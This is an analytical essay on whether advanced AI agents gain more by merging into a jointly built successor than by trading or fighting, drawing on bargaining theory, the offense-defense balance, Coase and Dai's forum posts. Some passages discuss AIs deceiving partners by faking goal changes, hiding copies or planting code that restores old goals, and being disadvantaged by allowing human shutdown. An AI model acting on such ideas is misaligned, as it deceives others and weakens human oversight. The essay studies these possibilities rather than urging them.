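# Offense, Defense and the Gains from Merging among Advanced Agents

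## Merging, trade and the balance of attack and defense

Two agents that want different things from the same resources can deal with each other in four ways. They can fight, and the winner takes whatever is left after the war. They can live side by side, each keeping enough force to deter the other. They can trade, which here includes any bargain between parties who remain separate, from an exchange of goods to a border treaty. Or they can merge into one agent that serves a compromise between their goals. States and companies have tried all four. The idea of a complete merger, which leaves nobody still pursuing the old goals, comes from discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, because software might achieve this fully, while federations and merged companies achieve it only in part.

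*Values handshakes*, an entry on the internet forum LessWrong, includes an example by the essayist Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two went to war, each would risk destruction and divert resources from paperclips or thumbtacks to weapons, and the winner might be too weak to resist a third party. They could instead sign a treaty and take half the universe each. Alexander prefers that both rewrite themselves as a single successor. If they agree that one of them would have had a 60% chance of winning the war, the successor gives that AI's values 60% of the weight and the other's 40%.

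### What it means to merge

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent acts to make that number as high as possible on average. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. For example, an agent that assigns 0, 6 and 10 to three outcomes will choose a guaranteed 6 over an even chance of 0 or 10, because the gamble averages 5.

With that in hand, merging has a fairly exact meaning. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, described two AIs that build a third, which tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. In symbols, the successor maximizes

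w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where U_A and U_B are the two original utility functions and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's. Agents that can modify themselves have another route to the same end: each rewrites itself to maximize the agreed combination, and no third machine is necessary.

Before setting the weights, the two AIs must agree on a common scale for their utility functions, because doubling every number in A's function doubles A's influence on the successor without changing how A itself behaves. Even with a common scale, a 60/40 weighting may not divide the universe 60/40. Suppose each AI's utility is the fraction of the universe that becomes its favorite object. Every star is then worth 0.6 to the successor as paperclips and 0.4 as thumbtacks, so it makes only paperclips. Agents with goals of this kind would do better to choose the weights by lottery before they build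 the successor, which gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the fighting.

When agents trade, each keeps its own utility function and honors a bargain only while doing so serves its interests or somebody enforces it. Trade therefore involves transaction costs, the costs of finding, negotiating, checking and enforcing deals. Dai observed that a merger between companies removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise because the people inside a firm have aims of their own. His case for merging AIs rests on the hope that a successor built for the purpose would have no such aims. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between civilizations in different parts of a very large universe, argues that the parties get the full gains from trade only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions.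 A perfect trading relationship would therefore look much like a merger from outside, and the practical question is how far real bargains fall short of that.

### Why there is usually a deal, and why it can fail

The standard theory of why rational parties fight comes from political science. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, have even odds of winning a war over it, and would each lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 40 and 60. These splits make up the bargaining range. Fearon (1995) proved in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this range exists under broad conditions. If A wins with probability p, and the two sides' losses from fighting are c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, A's share can range from p − c_A to p + c_B.

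The width of the bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war. Better odds for A shift the range without widening it. At 80%, it runs from 70 to 90, which is still 20 across. By not fighting, two agents can therefore save exactly what the war would have cost, and a treaty that holds saves as much as a merger.

Fearon's proof rests on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, neither side is risk-seeking over the stakes, and the prize is divisible. The third seems the weakest, since some prizes cannot be split, but Fearon argues that side payments, links to other issues or a lottery can usually substitute for dividing the prize. He notes that Mafia dons apparently avoided costly internal wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. He also treats each state as a single rational actor, which is a strong assumption about governments but may fit an agent with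 one utility function better.

If a deal nearly always exists, wars between rational parties need some further explanation, and Fearon finds two main ones.

One is private information, together with the incentive to misrepresent it. In the example above, suppose each side is certain that it would win. Each then values war at 90, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Talking would help if the parties could believe each other, but a weak party gains by claiming to be strong, so there is little reason to believe the claim. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Japan could not easily correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to trust unsupported claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

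The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later profit by breaking it. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken about anything. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If the side that strikes first has a 65% chance of winning the earlier prize of 100, a surprise attack is worth 65 − 10 = 55 to either side. Each then needs at least 55 to leave the other alone, which would take 110 in total. Both would still be better off with an even split than with a war in which they attack at the same moment and expect 40 each, but without an enforcer, neither can count on the other to honor the split. If striking first gave only a 55% chance of winning, each would need 45, and any split that gave each side between 45 and 55 would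 hold.

Shifts in power can do the same damage. A side that is growing stronger cannot commit to keep accepting today's terms, so its rival may choose to fight while the odds are still good. On Fearon's account, the declining side fears a later attack less than the worse peace it would have to accept later.

He is cautious about how often the extreme case occurs. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he finds no sign that even they thought war unavoidable for that reason. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages shrink the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

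### The offense–defense balance

Those examples turn on how well attacks work. The offense–defense balance is how easy attack is relative to defense, for given forces on each side. Scholars have defined it in several ways:

- **Ease of conquest.** For Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, offense dominates when conquest is fairly easy; one of his measures is the probability that a determined aggressor could subjugate a state with comparable resources.
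- **Relative cost of forces.** Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory with what the defender's forces cost.
- **Chance of winning at given forces.** Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, start from a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's forces into its chance of winning. The balance is then everything apart from the forces themselves that tilts the result toward attacker or defender.

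The last definition applies most widely. It does not depend on territory, and *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* applies it to cyberattacks as well as ground invasions. It is also broad enough for Bressler and colleagues to include technology, doctrine, geography, nationalism and psychology. Van Evera would add alliances, which a model of only two states leaves out.

Van Evera uses a simple example to show why the balance matters so much. Suppose one state has twice the forces of another, and the ratio then reverses. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither state could conquer the other before or after the shift, so little has changed. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the state that could have conquered the other is now likely to be conquered itself. Van Evera adds that conquest is almost never easier than defense in absolute terms,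 and he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual.

"Offensive advantage" can also mean different things in a formal model, and not all of them make war more likely. Fearon separates better odds for the attacker, lower costs for the attacker, and more decisive outcomes, where total victory or defeat is more likely and stalemate less likely. Only better odds create the gunslingers' problem. Lower costs for the attacker narrow the bargaining range, and more decisive outcomes may even discourage war, because a state that cares above all about survival has more to lose. Van Evera grants that this last argument seems deductively sound, but he knows of very few policymakers who treated easy conquest as a reason for caution. Agents that reason more carefully than policymakers might treat it as one, so the historical record is a weaker guide to their behavior than to that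 of states.

### What merging gains and what it costs

The gain from merging is how much better off two agents are than under the best arrangement they could reach while separate. That arrangement may be an armed peace, which holds only because each side keeps paying for enough arms to deter the other. The costs of anarchy are what the agents lose there through arms and war, compared with a secure peace without arms. Arms do harm beyond their price because paying to deter lowers the value of the peace they protect, as Fearon (2018) argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. Victory can end the need for arms, and the economists Garfinkel and Syropoulos, summarizing earlier models, report that this prospect can undermine peace in the long run.

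A merger can save these costs, and it may bring other benefits too. So:

Gross gain = arms saved + expected war losses avoided + gains unrelated to conflict

Net gain = gross gain − costs of merging

"Expected" means that the losses from a war are multiplied by its probability. The sum includes only the arms that the two agents hold against each other, because a successor with other rivals still has to defend itself. The gains unrelated to conflict include anything the two agents can do better as one even if neither could threaten the other, such as pooling their knowledge.

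The first difficulty in merging is agreeing on the weights. Alexander's two AIs both know that the odds are 60 to 40. Agents that do not know the odds face Fearon's problem of private information again, because each wants a larger weight and so has reason to exaggerate its strength.

Each side must also verify that the successor will do what they agreed. Dai expects this to be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running, because both parties can inspect the successor as they build it. That is plausible but unproven, and it depends on whether they can tell from a design what utility function the successor will have.

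Merging agents are also exposed during the handover. The assets that change hands are sources of power, so an agent that gives them up early is vulnerable to one that waits. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and a war followed that both sides wished to avoid. A trusted third party could hold the merging agents' assets during the handover. Dai, who suggested such a party for agents that rewrite themselves, noted that this fails when only two agents are left, because there is no third.

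The last risk is that the successor's goals drift toward something neither parent wanted. Separate agents can at least resist each other's mistakes. Bressler and colleagues warn of a political version of this risk, in which consolidating power can entrench a bad regime.

An invented example shows how the terms interact. Two agents each have an income of 100 a year. Where attack is fairly easy, each spends 5 a year on arms, and there is a 1% chance each year of a war that would cost them 200 in total. Where defense is strong, each spends 0.5 a year and there is no chance of war. In both settings, merging brings a benefit of 1 a year unrelated to conflict, but has a 2% chance of producing a successor that is worthless to both.

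| Per year, both agents together | Attack fairly easy | Defense strong |
|---|---|---|
| Arms saved | 10 | 1 |
| Expected war losses avoided | 2 | 0 |
| Gains unrelated to conflict | 1 | 1 |
| **Gross gain** | **13** | **2** |
| Expected loss from drift (roughly) | 4 | 4 |
| **Left to repay the one-off costs** | **9** | **−2** |

If agreement, verification and the handover use up a total of 50, the gains from merging make up for it within six years in the left-hand column but never do in the right-hand column.

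The table treats the burdens of merging as fixed, an assumption that favors merging where attack is easy. Van Evera argues that when conquest is easy, states break agreements more readily because they gain more by cheating, and they demand stricter verification even as secrecy makes verification harder. If the same goes for agreements to merge, the agents with the most to gain from a merger will often be the least able to arrange it. Bressler and colleagues argue that federation would spare states both military spending and the damage of war, but that commitment problems and nationalist preferences often rule it out.

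The thesis is that most of the gross gain from merging comes from savings on arms and war, and that both savings depend on the offense–defense balance. If so, merging is worth little where defense is strong, or where deterrence and trade already keep the peace with little spending on arms. The thesis is not true by definition. If the gains unrelated to conflict are 20 instead of 1, the merger yields a net gain in both columns. The gain also need not rise steadily as attack gets easier. Bressler and colleagues model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and find that the states are worst off when neither attack nor defense has the advantage.

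## The case that advanced agents gain much by merging

Wei Dai's argument for merging starts from the costs of doing business rather than from war. Companies that trade pay transaction costs and miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these losses but adds agency costs. In 2008 Dai suggested that AIs would find merging much more attractive than companies do, because the AIs would have to check only once, while building their successor, that it will pursue the agreed goals.

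The argument compares the recurring costs of staying separate with the one-time cost of merging. Suppose that trading costs two agents 1% of their joint income every year, while building and checking a successor costs one full year's income. The merger pays for itself in a century, so it is worthwhile for agents that expect to last for millions of years. But even after a million years, the merged agents are only about 1% richer than they would have been. The gain can be large only if the recurring costs are large, and the most likely sources of such costs are arms and war.

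Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until it became a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Minds that rewrite themselves instead of building a successor would need a trusted third party to merge, so Dai thought they might get no further than two blocs. Those blocs could still spend heavily on arms against each other.

Within two months, Dai had found a flaw in his own proposal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives the example of an AI that scores 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another with the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance if they fought or split the universe evenly. A successor that maximized the sum of their utility functions would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was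 slight. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. A lottery over the weights solves this problem too, because it gives each AI close to an even chance.

Differences in belief are harder to handle. Suppose two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess, which it values at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. Since that is less than 2, it would leave the safe alone, and neither AI would agree to that. Dai concluded that rational AIs may sometimes be willing to merge only into a successor that standard decision theory counts as irrational. He later turned to cooperative game theory, which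 studies binding agreements, because its solutions give every party a reason to join. In the safe example, the AIs could instruct their successor to try both combinations.

### Building the successor

Participants in discussions on LessWrong have proposed a procedure for merging:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint successor.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer their resources to it.
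4. The originals shut down, and the successor pursues the combined goals.

Neither AI has to prove that it is trustworthy or show the other its own code. Both inspect the successor instead.

The side that transfers its resources first is still at risk if the other does not follow. In a later forum post that built on an idea of Tim Freeman's, Dai proposed a remedy. The successor is instructed to act exactly as A would have if B does not transfer its resources, and exactly as B would have if A does not. An AI that transfers first then loses nothing, because its resources keep serving its own goals until the other side follows.

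Readers of that post turned the idea into a small game. Each player names a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the players get the result of that plan; if not, each carries out its fallback. The readers showed that the players can sustain any outcome that gives each at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does.

Fearon's gunslinger example shows what merging could achieve. An even split of the prize was worth 50 to each gunslinger, but a promise to split it could not hold because a surprise attack was worth 55. If both attacked at once, each expected 40. In the merger game, each can name the even split as its plan and attack as its fallback. Refusing the plan then brings at most 40, so both accept 50. But this result depends on the rule that nobody can attack until both have named their plans. Real gunslingers could shoot during the negotiations,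 so a merger would have to survive a period in which a surprise attack is still worth more than the split.

It may also be hard to verify that the originals have shut down. One of Dai's critics observed that people find it hard to hide from a government because they have bodies, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere in the world might break its agreements fairly easily. An AI could hand over 95% of its resources, shut down in public and leave a copy running elsewhere. The instructions for a failed handover would not help, because the handover would seem to have succeeded. A successor that holds nearly everything could ignore the copy if defense is strong, but not if a small force can do great damage.

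Dai answers worries of this sort by arguing that AI designers, or evolution, will be able to explore a much larger range of minds than biology has. Some of those minds will coordinate far better than humans do, and that advantage will favor them. This is a good reason to think that such minds are possible, but it is less clear how any of them would prove that it had left no copies behind.

Building a merged agent may also take time. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario from early 2026 whose author worked with the team behind the forecast *AI 2027*, three rival AIs agree to divide space 50/25/25 and jointly design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. The original AIs survive, so this is a treaty with a purpose-built enforcer rather than a full merger, but both require building something that all parties can trust. The AIs need nearly a year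 to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the first months they hold the deal together by shutting down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, and even at the end they are not entirely sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they intended. The story suggests that merging could require a large one-off sacrifice of time and computing power, though it is not evidence about real AIs.

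### Bargaining, enforcement and the price of a war

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, divides any conflict into two problems, bargaining and enforcement. Bargaining means choosing among the outcomes that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Enforcement means reaching the chosen outcome without anyone cheating. Slepnev considers bargaining hard because repeated attempts to find a fair rule have failed, and he thinks the hardest part is distinguishing it from extortion. If bargaining were solved, he thinks enforcement would be easy enough for AIs. The simplest way to picture it is that they jointly build a successor and give it all their resources.

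Dai also sees enforcement as the area where AIs could most improve on humans. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he argued that AIs will probably coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale. One reader suggested that war happens only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, since otherwise they would agree to skip the fighting. Dai replied with a counterexample.

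Both sides know that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead, with nine of the ten numbers for A, and save $1 trillion each. Without enforcement, A takes over B if it wins the roll and goes to war if it loses. B's chance of being conquered is then

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

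With the die roll, B's chance of survival falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, so B has good reason to fight instead. If A loses the roll, attacking still pays if it values conquering B at more than about $1.1 trillion, because a 90% chance of winning that much covers the cost of the war. B might offer to surrender in return for compensation for its one-in-ten chance, but A could take the compensation back once it was in control.

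A merger removes the temptation because A no longer exists as a separate country. Both countries hand their forces to the successor before the roll, which then determines the successor's goals. If B wins the roll, nobody with an army still wants to conquer B. Compensation also becomes safe, because B receives it as weight in the successor's goals rather than as property that A could seize. The two sides save the full $2 trillion.

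Supporters of merging apply the same reasoning to arms. Two AIs could predict how an arms race and a war between them would go, and set the weights to match the predicted outcome without going through either. In one forum example, a paperclip maximizer has a button that would destroy half of everything the other side values. The merged AI makes more paperclips because the button exists, even though nobody presses it. If a war to stop the paperclip maximizer would destroy resources worth X, the other side could spend X/2 on paperclips and still be better off than if it had fought.

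A critic in the same discussion objected that this gives the paperclip maximizer a reason to build more buttons. If concessions grow with the damage an AI can do, it will invest in doing damage until the other side prefers to negotiate. The reply was that the parties will account for the arms race when they bargain, so they need not actually have one. That works if the weights depend on the arms each side could build, but if they depend on the arms each side already has, each side gains by arming before the talks begin. Two AIs that meet before either has armed might avoid this problem, but AIs that only expect to meet later could find weapons easier to demonstrate than the ability to make them.

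Secrets are another obstacle. Suppose A demands a larger share because it has a hidden advantage, and B wants proof, but the proof would give the advantage away. The proposed solution is for the two to agree on how to check the claim, and for B to commit in advance to concede more if the check succeeds. B might commit by building its own successor while A watches. Critics answered that A weakens its position by admitting it has a secret. They added that a neutral check would require both sides to reveal everything to an arbiter that controlled all their relevant resources, so they would have to merge before they could bargain. A weak side could also exaggerate its strength or prolong the talks while it grew. One defender of merging accepted that we know almost nothing about how AIs would bargain, and claimed only that both sides would prefer bargaining to war.

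### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An AI normally has a strong reason to protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that dealing with other agents can give it a stronger reason to change them. (The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.) They expect an AI to change its utility function when doing so would better serve its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe the change. An AI that quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else does not meet these conditions.

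Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, and Alice can foresee this. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it strongly prefers to keep its word, she can believe the promise. Once others know it can make this change, refusing looks dishonest. Agents may therefore face pressure to bind themselves even when there is no threat of war.

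Agents can use the same ability to spoil bargains. In another of the paper's examples, two agents must divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that has altered itself to find anything below $80 intolerable will probably get $80, but two such agents facing each other will get nothing. This is Slepnev's extortion problem again, and the ability to rewrite goals makes it worse.

Changing its goals can also lead an agent to accept later changes that its original goals would oppose. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that ally by each agreeing to value both objects equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make by joining it outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer is now opposed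 to paperclips. It should have insisted from the start on a clause forbidding any later change that would leave it worse off by its original goals.

An AI would best serve its old goals by convincing others that it had changed them when it had not. It might also change sincerely but leave behind a hidden virus that later restores the old goals. Its partners and the changed AI itself would both fear this, and the AI would spend resources searching for such a virus. Miller and colleagues conclude that these problems reduce the value of changing goals. The same problems also weaken Dai's claim that the parties need to check only once. Building a new successor helps because it never had old goals to return to, but either parent could still try to hide something in its design.

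The paper's most pessimistic case is a crowded world in which many AIs with the same technology are struggling to survive. Each can gain a slight edge by giving up a little more of its original goals to become a more attractive ally. The survivors converge on nearly the same utility function, which keeps almost nothing of what any of them first wanted, so their cooperation is worth little by the standards of their original goals. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to limit how much weight each gives to pleasing the others, but each would be tempted to cheat.

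### Goals that nobody can write down

Taking a weighted average of two AIs' utility functions presupposes that each AI has one. Critics of Dai's 2019 post doubted this, because even an AI that acts as if it were maximizing something may encode its goal in a neural network in a form that is hard to make explicit. Dai replied that the AIs would not have to write their goals down. If they could isolate the parts of each network that encode their goals, they could build a successor that optimizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs, although they would probably have to understand the parts to settle on the weights. Some AIs might be unable to separate their goals from the rest of their workings, but Dai saw no reason why AIs with separable goals should be much less intelligent, and he argued that they would win out because they could merge.

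When the objection returned in 2023, defenders of merging replied with an argument that doesn't rely on utility functions. They said AIs can negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise, whatever form those values take. The closest human equivalent may be raising children together, but parents usually keep their property for as long as they can, whereas merging AIs would hand theirs to the successor as soon as possible. The defenders also expect merging to be easier for AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, than for AIs with complicated ones.

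Under this reply, merging is still possible but less exact. Without utility functions there is no precise 60/40 weighting to verify, so each side must judge from the successor's design and behavior whether it got what it was promised. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, suspects that advanced AIs will hesitate to create even their own direct successors without robust guarantees about the successors' goals. They would have at least as much reason to hesitate over a merged successor, which would have to preserve a compromise between different goals.

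Gatlen also finds cooperation between the rival AIs of *AI 2027* implausible, because their power is so unequal and negotiation would be so difficult. Unequal power should not prevent a deal by itself, since on Fearon's account it changes the terms but not the width of the bargaining range. The difficulty of negotiating is a real obstacle to a merger as much as to a treaty.

### Competition from agents that can merge

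Another reason Dai expects mergers is that agents that can merge should outcompete agents that cannot. Large companies lose a great deal to shirking, the monitoring needed to limit it, infighting and red tape, and these losses get worse as companies grow. A merged AI could avoid most of them.

The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that future machines would keep the peace among themselves by law and that humans could live under the same law. Dai thought that machines that merge would not need that law. He also thought that some safety measures might put an AI at a disadvantage, because an AI that allows humans to shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that does not.

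One commenter objected that evolution does not simply reward cooperation, because an organism does even better if it takes the benefits without contributing. Dai answered that he meant only cooperation with some mechanism to ensure that it is mutual. Another commenter supported him with a historical comparison. European powers divided up much of Africa and Asia more or less peacefully, so any people that had counted on the balance of power or on European law for protection would have been badly mistaken. But although these powers coordinated well enough to defeat outsiders, they went on fighting each other and did not unite.

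Other critics accept that AIs may one day merge but question the timing. They argue that the ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually, so AIs may come to run the world when they are only modestly better at coordinating than humans, and would still usually settle differences through law and trade. Developers already combine AI models by manipulating their internal numbers directly, but one of these critics doubts that this reliably produces an agent that pursues the goals of both. Defenders reply that gradual progress can still end in a single agent. The timing objection is a good reason not to expect mergers soon, but it doesn't affect how much they would save once they worked. Dai returned to the subject in November 2025, when *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his list of AI risks that he has tried to make clearer, linked back to the 2019 post.

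Dai's work on joint construction limits what he can claim for merging in particular. He conjectured that AIs able to read each other's source code could reach exactly the same agreements as AIs able to merge. He reasoned that they would probably all rewrite themselves to use the same decision procedure, which would in effect make them one machine in several places. Slepnev likewise expects most methods of enforcement to lead to the same set of outcomes. If they are right, AIs that could merge safely could also bind themselves to an agreement in other ways, and countries A and B could save their $2 trillion without handing their forces to a successor.

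## The case that bargaining and trade leave little to gain

Dai's conjecture about readable source code also supports the opposing view, because two agents that can verify a merger can probably also verify each other's compliance with a treaty. A treaty could then give them most of the benefits of a merger while each keeps its own goals and property.

### When deals cost nothing

The economic principle behind this view comes from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which considers a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighboring farm and destroy crops. A third steer adds $3 a year to the damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give the steer up, so keeping it still costs him $3 in money he turns down. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3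 to him, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

When bargaining is free, separate owners of the farm and the herd make the same choice as a single owner of both would, so common ownership adds nothing because there is no waste for a merger to remove. Ownership still matters a great deal to agents with different goals, because it decides whose goals get more resources.

Real bargaining has transaction costs, which Coase thinks prevent many deals. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), he had already used such costs to explain why companies exist. A company replaces many separate contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. As a company grows, organizing gets more expensive and managers make more mistakes, which is why one giant company does not run the whole economy. A company stops growing when one more transaction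 would cost as much inside it as on the market.

Dai expects merged AIs to avoid most of the inefficiencies of size. If he is right, they could grow far larger than companies do, but merging would still save only the resources they would have lost in dealing with each other. Better communication and more reliable agents would also make contracts more efficient, which would leave less for a merger to save.

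Coase says that there can be no market until somebody has established who has which rights, and this condition matters more for armed agents than it did for the farmer. He also grants that the cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to extract a bigger payment, but he treats this as a preliminary that doesn't affect the final result. When armed agents build up their forces to extract more from each other, they start an arms race, which can use up much of what they are bargaining over. Coase's argument therefore shows that merging gains little where something already protects each agent's property.

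### Law among agents with different goals

Robin Hanson thinks that law can provide this protection even among agents of very unequal ability. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares choosing what future robots should be like with choosing a country to move to. Most emigrants would look for a place that rewarded their skills, sold what they liked cheaply and kept theft and violence in check, rather than consult surveys of its people's values. A retiree has few skills to sell, but still needs neighbors who respect property. Hanson concludes that humans should want capable, law-abiding robots and need not care much what the robots want, as long as they get it by trade. The same reasoning applies to two AIs. If law prevents theft and violence between them, their different goals do them little harm, so they would gain little by combining those goals.

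Hanson's follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why the strong might respect such a law. Most people could agree to rob the retired, but they would have to organize the robbery, and success would make the next one easier, so each participant would have more reason to fear being the next victim. Groups with many ties to the rest of society are especially hard to rob, because they hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest another target.

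*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, gives a more exact account. A very large group commits in advance to help the victim in any smaller conflict, so a strong agent that attacks a weak one faces a much stronger coalition. Anyone trying to break the arrangement must secretly recruit a majority, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. The arrangement doesn't depend on compassion, so it could work among AIs. It fails if one agent is more powerful than all the others combined. It is also at risk if something obvious, such as separate laws, divides the agents into two groups, because a majority could then form along that division with little need to conspire.

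These conditions limit where the argument applies. Two agents alone have no third parties to call on, so law of this kind can't protect them from each other. In a world with many agents it might work well, but each merger would reduce the number of independent agents that a would-be conqueror has to win over. Dai's reply that AIs able to merge would have no use for law assumes that merging is the more efficient way to keep the peace, which is far from obvious where law already works.

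Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes a similar case for trade. He distinguishes AIs that serve someone because they share that person's goals from AIs that work for a wage. A paperclip maximizer, for example, could take a job and spend its earnings on paperclips. If it became far more capable than everyone else, it could earn more and would have less need to take anything by force. If it tried to seize the world, it might fail, any ally it recruited could expose the plan, and the fighting would destroy resources. Barnett also expects AIs to become obsolete as better ones appear, which gives them a reason to oppose any custom of robbing those who have become obsolete.

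Some of his opponents reply that a vastly superior AI would no more need to trade with humans than humans need to trade with ants. This objection is serious when one side has little to offer and cannot defend itself, but that side would also have little to bargain with in a merger.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* raises a different objection to Hanson, which is that someone gains much less from trading with the world economy than they would if it wanted above all to please them. That is true, but the larger gain comes from having everyone else adopt your goals. A merger can't give both parties that gain, since any weight one gains comes from the other.

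### What is left for merging to save

The earlier example of a prize worth 100 shows how much is at stake. A and B are equally likely to win a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, so war would leave them with 80 in total.

Suppose first that a court reliably enforces deals. A and B divide the prize peacefully and have 100 between them, as a merged agent would. If negotiating, checking and enforcing the deal uses up 1 of that, merging can save at most 1, and less if the merger also has to be negotiated.

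Now suppose that there is no court, the prize is an income of 100 in every period, and each side spends 5 per period on arms to deter the other. They keep 90 between them, so merging can save up to 10 per period. At an interest rate of 5% per period, a permanent saving of 10 is worth 200 today, or ten times the cost of the war. But if inspections allowed the two to cut spending to 1 each without merging, merging would save only 2 per period. Supporters of trade can fairly say that counting weapons should be no harder than checking a mind's goals.

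Private information makes the calculation harder. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) considers a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows its own value for the object but only the probabilities of the other's possible values, which don't depend on its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the two ranges of possible values overlap and have no gaps, no bargaining procedure can transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more, unless one side can expect to lose by taking part or an outsider contributes money.

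The buyer can gain by understating what the object is worth to it, and the seller by overstating. A procedure could remove this incentive by charging the buyer only what the seller says the object is worth and paying the seller what the buyer says it is worth. Neither could improve its price by lying. But the seller would receive more than the buyer paid, so an outsider would have to make up the difference. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the outsider would have to pay 1/6 on average, which equals the two parties' average combined gain from trading.

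Without this subsidy, even under the best possible procedure, the parties trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They can achieve this with a simple game in which both name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the object at 0.40 will ask for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.60 will offer about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though trading would have created 0.20 of value.

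The expected loss follows from adding up the gains over all possible pairs of values. If x is the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, its probability density is 1 − x for x between 0 and 1. So:

Every worthwhile trade: ∫ x(1 − x) dx from 0 to 1 = 1/6

Best feasible procedure: ∫ x(1 − x) dx from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The second figure is about 84% of the first. Nearly half of the worthwhile trades fail (7 in 16), but those are the trades with the least to gain. If the price is fixed in advance at 0.5 and the parties can only accept or refuse it, they still get 75% of the possible gain.

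These percentages describe a sale and don't carry over directly to war, where A and B may disagree about their strength. But if private information destroyed the same share of the 20 that peace saves, A and B would lose about 3.

Merging can bring the same loss. A merged agent has nobody to bluff, but its parents must negotiate the merger while they are still separate. If the merged agent is to give each object to the parent that valued it more, both parents will exaggerate how much they want everything. The merged agent could discourage this by giving a parent less weight in other decisions the more it claims, but that weight would then serve as money, and the parties would again face the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) counts mergers and acquisitions among the negotiations in which payments play a central part,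 and describes private information as a serious obstacle to such deals.

Agents that stay separate can get around the problem in two ways. If each can read the other's values directly, neither can misstate its own, whether in a contract or in a merger. The agents can also commit to a procedure before they know their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier procedure that is always efficient without outside money, although a party that already knows its value may expect to lose by joining. Agents that commit early enough don't have that reason to refuse.

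A merger still has the advantage that the successor has no reason to hide its discoveries from itself. Separate agents keep learning things they would rather hide from each other, and an early contract may not cover all of them. Merging agents face the problem of misstated values only once, when they set the weights, while separate agents may face it in every new deal.

### Programs that read each other's code

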